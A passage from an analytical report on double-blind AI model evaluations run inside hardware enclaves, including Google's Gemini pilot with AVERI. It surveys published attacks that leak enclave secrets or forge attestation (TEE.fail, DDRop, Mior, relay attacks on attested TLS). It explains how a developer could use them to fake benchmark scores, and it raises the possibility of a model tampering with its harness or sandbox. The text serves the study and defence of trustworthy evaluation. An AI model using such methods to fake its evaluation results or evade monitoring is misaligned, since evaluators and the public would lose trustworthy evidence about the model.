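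The trial left several problems unsolved. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be if the architecture were secret. Larger models need many graphics processors, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that a result was sound, like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

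### Why each side wants secrecy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the underlying conflict with sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_M the information it requires from the evaluator. *P*_E and *R*_E are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if

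*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to keep secret. When an evaluator tests a model through an API, for example, it has to send the test questions to the developer's computers. The evaluator may need access to the model's internal calculations, or to a version without safety training that shows what the model could do at its most dangerous.

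Evaluators have several reasons to hide their questions. Questions that reach the training data no longer measure how well a model handles new problems, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous. A developer that knows the scoring method can also tune its model to that method. Bucknall and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test. The test's owners held back the fully secret version because OpenAI's API would have exposed it.

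Contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept outside tests confidential, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues write in the pilot's technical report that test questions could still leak into training by accident. Neither text cites a case in which such a contract failed. The need for stronger protection therefore depends on how much an evaluator would lose from a leak it might never discover.

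Bucknall and colleagues also count assurances as information, including the assurance that the evaluator is testing the version customers will use. This part of their argument matters more to someone reading a score. A developer may have a commercial reason to submit a different version, because the one that does best in a safety test may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. But a developer could attach the same identifier to two different models. A hash that an enclave computes from the weights would expose the switch.

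### The parties and the machine

Trask and colleagues call an evaluation double-blind if the developer cannot see the test and the evaluator cannot see the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded in January 2026, carried out the first evaluation. In its founding paper, Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

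AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems respond safely to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for each language. AVERI selected prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

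Google supplied the model and a virtual machine on its own cloud, with Intel TDX and a single Nvidia H100. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the PySyft software managed the submission, approval and execution of each side's code.

The evaluators were more independent of Google than the technical report on their work was. Half of the report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, including Trask, who is also at OpenMined. AVERI took no payment for the evaluation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

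### From agreement to result

Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the test questions and any code of its own. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
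3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real files and code, with secret passages of the code hidden if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with evidence that the hidden passages obey certain restrictions, and approves it.
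7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

In AVERI's evaluation, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers.

### How the enclave restricts hidden code

An enclave normally protects its user from the owner of the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, two users share the enclave and also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the enclave's signed hash of the program before sending a balance.

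The millionaires can trust the program because both have read all of it. But a developer may not want to show an evaluator the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. The solution relies on how programs are built from smaller functions, which are built from even smaller ones. At some level the functions are too basic to be trade secrets. One example is a function in an open-source library that adds two arrays of numbers.

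The developer can therefore hide part of its code, as long as the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list. A program called syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere from which it would leave. The evaluator can't read the hidden lines, but it knows that they can't send its questions to the developer. The same method lets an evaluator hide its grading code without putting the weights at risk.

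The model's answers leave the enclave, and hidden code could copy a question into an answer. A developer that received the full answers could learn the questions from them, so the protection depends partly on who receives the answers in step 7.

The approved list also only restricts where data can go. Evaluators cannot use it to confirm that the hidden code runs the declared model, because a stronger model uses the same basic operations and would pass the same check.

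### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Google could not apply the restriction to all of its code because Gemini relies on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work for this project. Trask and colleagues report that, as a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, so it had to trust Google not to have put anything in the code outsiders could not check that would leak the evaluator's prompts. Isaac and colleagues nevertheless state without qualification that Google cannot see those prompts.

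The operating system was a second weakness. The ideal design calls for reproducible builds of all the software above the chip's firmware. The pilot used Google's Confidential Space, whose source code is open. Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

The ideal design also lets each party verify the attestation report without a central service. In the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the report, so the evidence about the machine came partly from the company whose model was being tested. The protection depended on Intel and Nvidia hardware of a kind that researchers have successfully attacked.

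The technical report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 article by Nvidia. The team did not measure the overhead in the pilot. Based on the separate H100 tests described earlier, it was probably small but may have been above 5%.

### What readers can check

Neither evaluation led to a public score. MINT Research, summarizing AVERI's report by Carly Tryens, writes that AVERI confidentially gave Google qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The partners published only the method.

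If a score had been published, readers would still have had to trust AVERI, because its staff graded the answers after decrypting them, apparently outside the enclave. An attestation report could help show which software had produced the answers, but not that AVERI had graded them correctly. The score would also have been hard to compare with official AILuminate grades, because MLCommons uses a group of specially tuned models to judge answers.

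The evidence about which model ran is also incomplete. In the published design, the parties check the attestation report before the developer sends the weights, so they would need a further attested hash to identify the weights. Trask and colleagues do not mention such a hash or publish the attestation report. Without the hash, Google could in principle have loaded a different version of Gemini, the kind of switch Bucknall and colleagues warn about.

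Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already available through Google's public API, so AVERI could have used the statistical tests described earlier to check whether the enclave was running the same model. Harmless prompts would have been enough, so the comparison would not have had to reveal any confidential questions.

The pilot is therefore better evidence that an enclave can protect secrets than that it can verify a score. A large developer agreed to put proprietary weights on the same machine as a benchmark organization's unused questions, and neither gave its secrets directly to the other. AVERI also received some evidence of which software was running, which an ordinary API would not have provided.

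### The distance from an agent evaluation

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in July 2025, it described the model as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family, though it also calls the model "frontier class". The model fitted on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues want to extend the system to clusters of machines, which the largest models need.

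The model also had no tools or network access. It received prompts and returned answers, so the pilot did not have to deal with changing tool lists, outside websites or long chains of actions.

Adding web access would conflict with the system's protection of the questions. An agent that searches the web has to include part of its task in the query, which leaves the enclave and can be read by the search company. If the developer also owned the search engine, it could learn about a test that the enclave was meant to hide. Tasks in a closed container would avoid this problem, but the attestation would cover the container and its tools only if they also ran on the attested machine.

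Trask and colleagues speculate that the method could help test highly capable models on tasks such as cybersecurity. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. Ordinary attestation would not do this, because it measures software only when it loads. Stopping the machine would require a monitor that keeps checking the software during the run, which they do not describe.

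### Legal agreements and code review

The technical report concludes that the main obstacle is now the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code, and no longer computing overhead. The 2024 trial supports this, since almost all of its 28 minutes went to preparation and approval. Trask and colleagues give no hours or costs for the Gemini pilot, so the report doesn't show how much work another evaluator should expect.

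Agent evaluations would probably need more of this work. An agent's harness and tools add code for both sides to review, and both would have to approve every later change.

Demand for such arrangements may also grow. MINT Research notes that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for adequate access for qualified outside evaluators. Tryens argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

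Trask and colleagues hope that standardized software will eventually do most of the checking and give a result as easy to read as the browser's lock icon. The participants in 2024 had asked for the same thing, but the Gemini pilot still needed extensive coordination between the organizations.

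## Demonstrated attacks on the protected hardware

The Gemini pilot depended on Intel and Nvidia chips, and most earlier prototypes used hardware from Intel, Nvidia or AMD. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have published about a dozen attacks on these products. Some let an attacker read data the enclave is meant to protect. Others produce a valid attestation report for software that never ran, which could make a false evaluation run look genuine.

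Nearly all of these attacks require an attacker who already controls the host machine's hypervisor, and sometimes also its BIOS, the software that starts the computer. Enclaves are meant to withstand such an attacker. The physical attacks also need an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

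| Attack | Made public | Platform | Access needed | Cost | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical | Not given by Intel | Secrets leaked | Outside stated protection |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical | $50 | Secrets leaked | Outside stated protection |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Secrets leaked; attestation forged on Intel | Outside stated protection; AMD plans no fix |
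| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No special equipment | Attestation forged, secrets leaked | Fixed |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No special equipment | Attestation forged, secrets leaked | Fixed |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, first generation | Software | No special equipment | Attestation forged | No action |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief physical visit | $159 in parts | Secrets leaked and attestation forged on TDX | Informed before publication |
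| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No special equipment | Attestation forged, secrets leaked | Fixes in stages from August 2026 |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | No special equipment | Secrets leaked | Fixes in stages from August 2026 |

### Attacks with physical access

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks on SGX as specific to third-generation Xeon processors. For a few weeks, an evaluator could therefore have avoided them by choosing a newer machine.

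In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a DDR5 interposer that hobbyists could build for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it on fifth-generation Xeon processors to extract a key on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. With that key, they could sign an attestation report for any software, on any computer, without an enclave. The machine they took the key from had the attestation status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it.

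Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The attack exposed a customer's secrets, but the researchers did not forge an AMD attestation report.

DDRop changes what the memory holds, whereas TEE.fail only reads the traffic between processor and memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the parts at $159 per device if someone builds ten, not counting research and assembly. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do everything else through software. DDRop also works at full memory speed, while TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. A developer attacking its own machine would not need to hide the device.

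On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine containing software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one. The platform then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's virtual machine. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents this, but not the forgery. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and earlier attacks had only read data from such systems.

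### Two weaknesses in memory encryption

Encryption is deterministic if the same data always produces the same encrypted text, or ciphertext. Current server processors encrypt memory in this way at any given address:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

Here *K* is the key, *a* the address, *m* the data and *c* the ciphertext. If *K* and *a* stay the same, equal data gives equal ciphertext. Suppose one address always holds either "pass" or "fail". An observer who learns which ciphertext corresponds to which word can read every later entry at that address without breaking the encryption.

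Intel describes TEE.fail as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for low-entropy data, meaning data that is easy to guess. Such a dictionary works only when the data has few possible values. A long random key has far too many, but the intermediate results of a calculation with that key may have few enough.

The processor could prevent this by adding a number *n* that changes each time it writes to the address:

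*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *n*, *m*)

The same word would then look different every time. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the older version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption in this way and resisted such attacks.

The second weakness is that server memory has no freshness check comparable to the nonce that lets an evaluator recognize an old attestation report. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so a processor cannot distinguish the latest value from an earlier one. If a grader changed a task from "pass" to "fail" and the update never reached memory, the enclave would later read "pass" without detecting an error. DDRop blocks updates in this way, though it targeted the processor's own records of which memory belongs to whom.

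Intel's older design was stronger but covered much less memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. To vary the encryption or detect old data, a processor must track the current version of every block of memory. These records grow with the memory, and the processor has to consult them constantly. An article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that the stronger encryption would seriously reduce performance at the scale of server memory.

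Language models need the larger memory. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the small model used in *Attestable Audits*, take up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, roughly 30 times the old limit.

A software update cannot remove these weaknesses from existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine through microcode, the low-level processor instructions that a manufacturer can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that ending deterministic encryption requires new hardware.

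### Attacks through software alone

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a table that records the owner and access permissions of each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when the machine starts, and later signs the attestation reports. Several attacks corrupt the table during start-up, so the protections are broken before the virtual machine begins to run.

*RMPocalypse* (October 2025) did this and forged attestation values. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde did the same in *FABRICKED* (2026) through a different flaw, which was disclosed in April according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

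*Mior* (2026) comes from some of the same researchers at ETH Zurich. It matters especially for evaluations because it needs neither an interposer nor a flaw in the software being tested. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests:

- The team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software.
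- The team read and changed the memory of a protected virtual machine, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

The researchers ran Mior on only one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but had no suitable machine to test them on. The attack worked even when AMD's ciphertext hiding option, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, was switched on.

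Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, along with an add-on device such as a graphics card. Most outsiders could not meet these requirements, but the owner of an AI server can install a modified BIOS and usually has graphics processors in the machine already. AMD tells customers that they need not trust the BIOS, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attack.

*SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in the same week, describes how software that controls the host can recover data left inside the processor. The attack does not forge reports. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine after changing its kernel to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same point without changing the kernel, but this part of the attack is less fully demonstrated than Mior's forgery.

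Two other attacks target a virtual machine that is already running. *Staleus* (2026) gives a malicious hypervisor read and write access inside a fully attested machine, and *StackWarp* (2026) interferes with the program's execution. Neither needs a forged attestation report, because the genuine one was correct when the chip signed it. An agent benchmark that runs for eight hours gives such an attacker much more time than a short question-and-answer test.

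### Forging the firmware version

An attestation report also states which firmware the processor runs, so that a verifier can reject machines with known flaws. An owner might load old, flawed firmware and try to pass it off as new. AMD therefore gives each firmware version its own signing key, derived from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form, the keys form a chain:

*k*_(*v*−1) = Hash(*k*_*v*)

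Version 5 firmware can calculate the version 4 key by hashing its own key, but it cannot calculate the version 6 key because nobody can reverse the hash. Old firmware should therefore never be able to sign as new firmware.

Shen and Qin broke this scheme on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, by extracting the root secret with software alone (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). Anyone with that secret can derive the key for any firmware version and sign a report that lists the newest one.

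The attack has two stages, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. An AMD expert saw no need to act on the second, because it depends on the first. That reply is hard to reconcile with AMD's reason for introducing a chain of separate keys, which was to protect customers from an owner who goes back to old firmware. Shen and Qin showed that such an owner can still deceive customers.

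### How a broken processor undermines GPU attestation

An Nvidia graphics processor signs its own attestation report, but the report does not by itself prove that a particular computer sent its work to that graphics processor. Evidence of that connection has to come from the protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD main processor, so that evidence is not trustworthy when the main processor fails.

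Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX attestation to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing check. They presented a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if the chip were their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without enclave protection while still passing the check. Both applications relied on dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running programs in TDX. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's system uses confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor.

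The attack used a genuine report from a different machine than the one doing the work, so it did not require breaking the Nvidia chip or forging its signature. In an evaluation, a verifier could see a valid H100 report without learning which model had answered or on which hardware.

This affects several of the designs described earlier, because each relies on the security of both its CPU and its GPU. PAL\*M, the Trusted Model Environment and the Gemini pilot combined Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100, while Omega and the 2024 trial combined AMD SEV-SNP with an H100.

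### Physical access and the makers' promises

Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will withstand physical tampering. Intel said that TEE.fail does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the same reason. A month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), it had also declined to fix a physical attack reported by a group that included the researchers behind Battering RAM.

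Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that companies buy confidential computing to protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the machine. They also mention tampering during delivery and governments compelling access.

Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, argues that enclaves serve the more modest purpose of protecting data from malicious software on the same system and letting customers check what is running. He says a processor can hardly defend an entire computer against physical tampering. That defense would take special anti-tamper hardware, like the kind banks and other firms use to store keys.

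The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are less vulnerable to these attacks, since an attacker has to install a device on the machine.

Guards don't protect against a developer that tests its model in its own data center, because they work for the developer. Chuang and colleagues found a similar problem in blockchain projects. The projects used enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, but the hardware makers relied on the operator for physical security. Some of those projects have since begun to restrict where the hardware may be located.

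The same objection applies to the Gemini pilot, because it ran on Google's own cloud after TEE.fail became public. The published accounts contain no indication that Google tampered with the machine.

### What each kind of attack would do to an evaluation

An attack that only leaks data threatens whoever does not own the machine. A developer that owns it could read the evaluator's secret questions and train its next model on them, while an evaluator that owns it could try to steal the developer's weights. Moving the test to the evaluator's computers therefore makes it harder for the developer to fake a score but increases the risk that its weights are stolen.

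An attacker may be able to steal model weights by extracting one short key instead of reading gigabytes from memory. In *Attestable Audits*, both parties encrypt their files so that only the enclave's private key can decrypt them. Someone who extracted that key and had kept a copy of the encrypted files could decrypt them all. The TEE.fail and Skyfall teams recovered keys from virtual machines. Those keys served other purposes, but their recovery shows that keys are realistic targets.

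A leak does not by itself change the score. If Skyfall were the only flaw, an attestation report could still be good evidence of which software had run, even though the questions would no longer be secret.

Forged attestation is worse for the reader of the score. In the earlier example, a developer altered its public harness to let the search tool consult a stored list of answers, and the measurement exposed the change. With a key like the one from TEE.fail, or with the methods of DDRop or Mior, the altered harness could present the expected measurement and pass the other three checks too. The signature would be valid, and the nonce would be fresh because the developer would produce the report on request. The hash of the tasks and result would match because the altered harness would calculate it from the tasks and result it sent to the evaluator.

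DDRop and Mior produce false reports on a machine that the attacker has tampered with, but a stolen Intel key works on any computer. A developer that extracted the key from one processor could therefore sign reports for any number of runs. Intel could presumably withdraw that processor's certificate, but only after learning that the key had leaked.

Each kind of harm can also lead to the other. Extracting the Intel key leaked a secret and made forgery possible. A forged report can also leak secrets, because a party normally sends its files only after checking the enclave's report. An evaluator who accepts a forged report may encrypt its questions for what looks like an enclave and send them to an ordinary computer.

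None of these teams attacked an AI evaluation, and forging a report would be deliberate fraud, a much bigger step than publishing the best of 27 variants. Still, the attacks show that a valid report does not rule out forgery by a determined owner. Switching between Intel and AMD does not solve the problem, because researchers have forged reports on both. In the attacks in the table, forgery on Intel required physical access, while on AMD control of the host's software was enough. None of these attacks targeted AWS Nitro Enclaves.

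### Fixes and remaining gaps in December 2026

AMD has given the software flaws the most attention. It lists a first set of fixes dated August 12, 2026, with new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips to follow later. Customers get these updates from their server maker, so many machines may remain exposed for some time after AMD releases them.

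AMD has also released fixes for RMPocalypse, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. A fix for Fabricked exists, but according to the Mior paper, it does not address the Mior attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw on some Zen 5 products that closely resembles Fabricked. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* acknowledges what appears to be Staleus.

In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD reports that it has released mitigations for the flaw behind StackWarp and rates its severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one common scale. The rating takes into account that the attacker needs administrator rights. A developer that runs its own test already has those rights, so such scores understate the danger in an evaluation.

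The physical attacks on memory remain largely unpatched. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel cannot repair the encryption engine in its existing chips. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. DDRop exploits a missing check in the memory encryption, so a complete fix would probably also need new hardware.

AMD has made at least one exception, fixing a different physical attack that it considers out of scope. Its notice, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), describes the attack, which Shen reported and which could let someone run their own code on the security processor. The fix covers the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD released the server fixes in November and December 2025 and published the notice in August 2026.

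On November 11, 2026, Kovacs reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD had together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

A fix protects an evaluator only if the machine's owner installs it, and the owner may want to cheat. The verifier therefore has to reject reports from older firmware. This could probably exclude machines still vulnerable to Mior if AMD's update changes the version shown in the report, because the published forgery replaced the measurement but not the firmware version. On EPYC Milan, the version is no longer reliable because BadFuse lets an attacker sign reports for any version. An evaluator worried about the owner would have to reject the whole Milan generation.

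## Who has to be trusted, and flaws in the attestation protocol

Even if the processor has no known flaw, trusting an attested score means trusting several organizations to be honest and competent, some of which may be the developer under another name. The encrypted connection between the evaluator and the enclave is also a weak point. In 2026, researchers showed that several common ways of tying this connection to the attestation can fail.

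### The chain behind one score

Suppose a developer rents a virtual machine with Intel TDX and an Nvidia GPU from a cloud company. The developer runs a public harness on it and reports that its agent solved 80% of the tasks, with a valid attestation report as evidence.

| Link | Party in this example | What an outsider can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their keys | Intel and Nvidia | The signatures lead back to the makers | The makers built the chips as described and kept the keys safe |
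| Chip firmware | Intel and Nvidia | The version in the report | What the closed firmware does |
| Boot firmware of the virtual machine | Cloud company | Its measurement | What it does, if the source is closed |
| The physical machine | Cloud company | Its owner, if the owner has issued a certificate for it | Nobody has tampered with it |
| Verification of the report | Cloud company's service, or the evaluator | Everything, given the raw report | The service's verdict, without the raw report |
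| Software image | Whoever built the harness | The source code produces this image, if the build is reproducible | The builder, if it is not |
| Expected measurement | Whoever published it | The value, by rebuilding the image | The publisher, without a rebuild |

Everything else depends on the chip makers' keys. The TEE.fail team forged reports using a stolen key, but Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that anyone able to certify a new key could also forge them. Outsiders cannot inspect how the makers create and store these keys. The Swiss NCSC, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, also concludes that users have to trust the hardware supplier.

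Confidential computing is meant to let users run software in the cloud without having to trust the cloud company. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains that it aims to keep the boot firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base, because the cloud company usually supplies them. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) compared the major clouds with this aim in *SoK* and found that every provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software. Most also required customers to rely on the provider for attestation.

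*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives two examples of cloud providers' code that customers cannot fully verify. Google publishes the boot firmware for its TDX machines and signs the measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. On Microsoft's Azure, the chip's initial measurement describes a Microsoft program that runs beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published that program's source code, but customers cannot confirm that the running copy was built from it.

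An evaluator also has to know what a measurement covers. On AMD machines, according to Eisoldt and colleagues, the measurement taken at launch typically includes only the virtual machine's firmware, so a developer could alter the harness without changing the measurement. Measured direct boot partly solves this by placing hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up command inside the firmware before the chip measures it. Gloria Z cites a Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's enclave system, which stressed the danger of leaving environment variables and similar settings unmeasured.

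### When one company fills several roles

People usually defend this chain by assuming, as Trask and colleagues do, that separate companies would have to collude to cheat. This assumption is reasonable if the developer rents from an unrelated cloud company and the evaluator itself checks Intel's signature. The developer would then have to persuade the cloud company or Intel to help, or find a flaw that a customer can exploit.

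It is much weaker if the developer owns the cloud. In the Gemini pilot, Google was the developer, owned the machine, supplied the boot software and verified the report. A company in that position has at least three ways to cheat without the chip maker's knowledge:

- It can attack the hardware, because it has the physical access and administrator rights that the published attacks require.
- It can hide a function in boot firmware whose source nobody else can read.
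- It can have its own verification service approve a false report, if the evaluator accepts the service's verdict without seeing the chip's signature.

The collusion argument fails because defeating one link can be enough to cheat. The Ritual employee's analysis describes another example, from Google's cloud. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the guest's kernel executes. Google published no signed reference values for the tables, so a verifier had nothing official to compare them with.

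The remaining deterrent is the risk that an employee would talk. The analysis quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business. This deterrent is stronger against attaching a device to a server in a guarded data center, which involves several people, than against changing the firmware, which a single insider with the right privileges might be able to do.

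Secrets are also at risk when one company has several roles. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a key service that releases the key to the encrypted model only after checking the enclave's report. The service can run in three places. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but the company could bypass the service's rules. Running the service on the model owner's machine avoids this, though the owner has to build it securely. A service inside the enclave keeps the key there permanently but is hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

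An evaluator faces the same choice for its test questions. If it stores the decryption key with a cloud company that is also the developer, the developer is technically able to decrypt the questions.

### What runs, but not where

Every machine that loads the same software image produces the same measurement, so a genuine attestation report can come from a different machine than the one the evaluator is connected to. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by making attestation part of the encrypted connection.

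Some versions of the attestation protocol replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this allows diversion, in which a client reaches a different server from the one it wanted. The evidence confirms the software, but without the certificate the client can't confirm the server's identity.

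A relay attack is a separate problem, and it remains even after a fix for diversion. It affects designs that send the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In outline:

1. The evaluator opens a connection and asks for attestation evidence.
2. The attacker's machine passes the request to a genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a valid report containing the evaluator's nonce.
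4. The attacker's machine presents this report as its own, and the evaluator sends it the confidential data.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal analysis of seven ways to bind the evidence to the connection. Four use a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a secret derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three use different combinations of the last three values. The team tested all seven with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none prevented a relay. The security conference ESORICS accepted the underlying paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet.

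Much of the difficulty is timing. The analysis examined whether the evidence was tied to the secret the two sides share, to the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and to the key that protects the data sent afterwards. An evaluator needs the evidence to be tied to the last key, because that key protects its questions. But Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the enclave sends its evidence before that key exists.

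To carry out the attack, the attacker must first obtain a short-lived private key from the genuine enclave, a condition that press coverage tended to omit. The official title of the vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, refers to "extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Sardar and colleagues say this does not require physical access, since faulty software or poor random numbers could expose the key. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that produced insufficiently random values, but acknowledge that it does not prove that any attested TLS product was compromised.

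In an evaluation, a relay could expose the test questions. It could also falsify the score if the evaluator checks the enclave only when connecting and then accepts whatever score arrives. In the procedure from Jin and colleagues, the enclave also attests a hash of the tasks and result at the end of the run, and the attacker's machine cannot produce that second report for a false result.

### Affected products and the standards group

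CVE-2026-33697 concerns Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential data, and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers reported the problem in October 2025, and the CVE entry appeared in March 2026. The problem attracted wider attention in July, when SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also named Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The published advisories cover Cocos AI, Contrast and several products from Privasys, but none of the evaluation prototypes described earlier.

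Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 rating with lower ratings for hardware attacks, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less useful for evaluations, because the ratings for hardware attacks, like the one for StackWarp, understate what a machine's owner can do.

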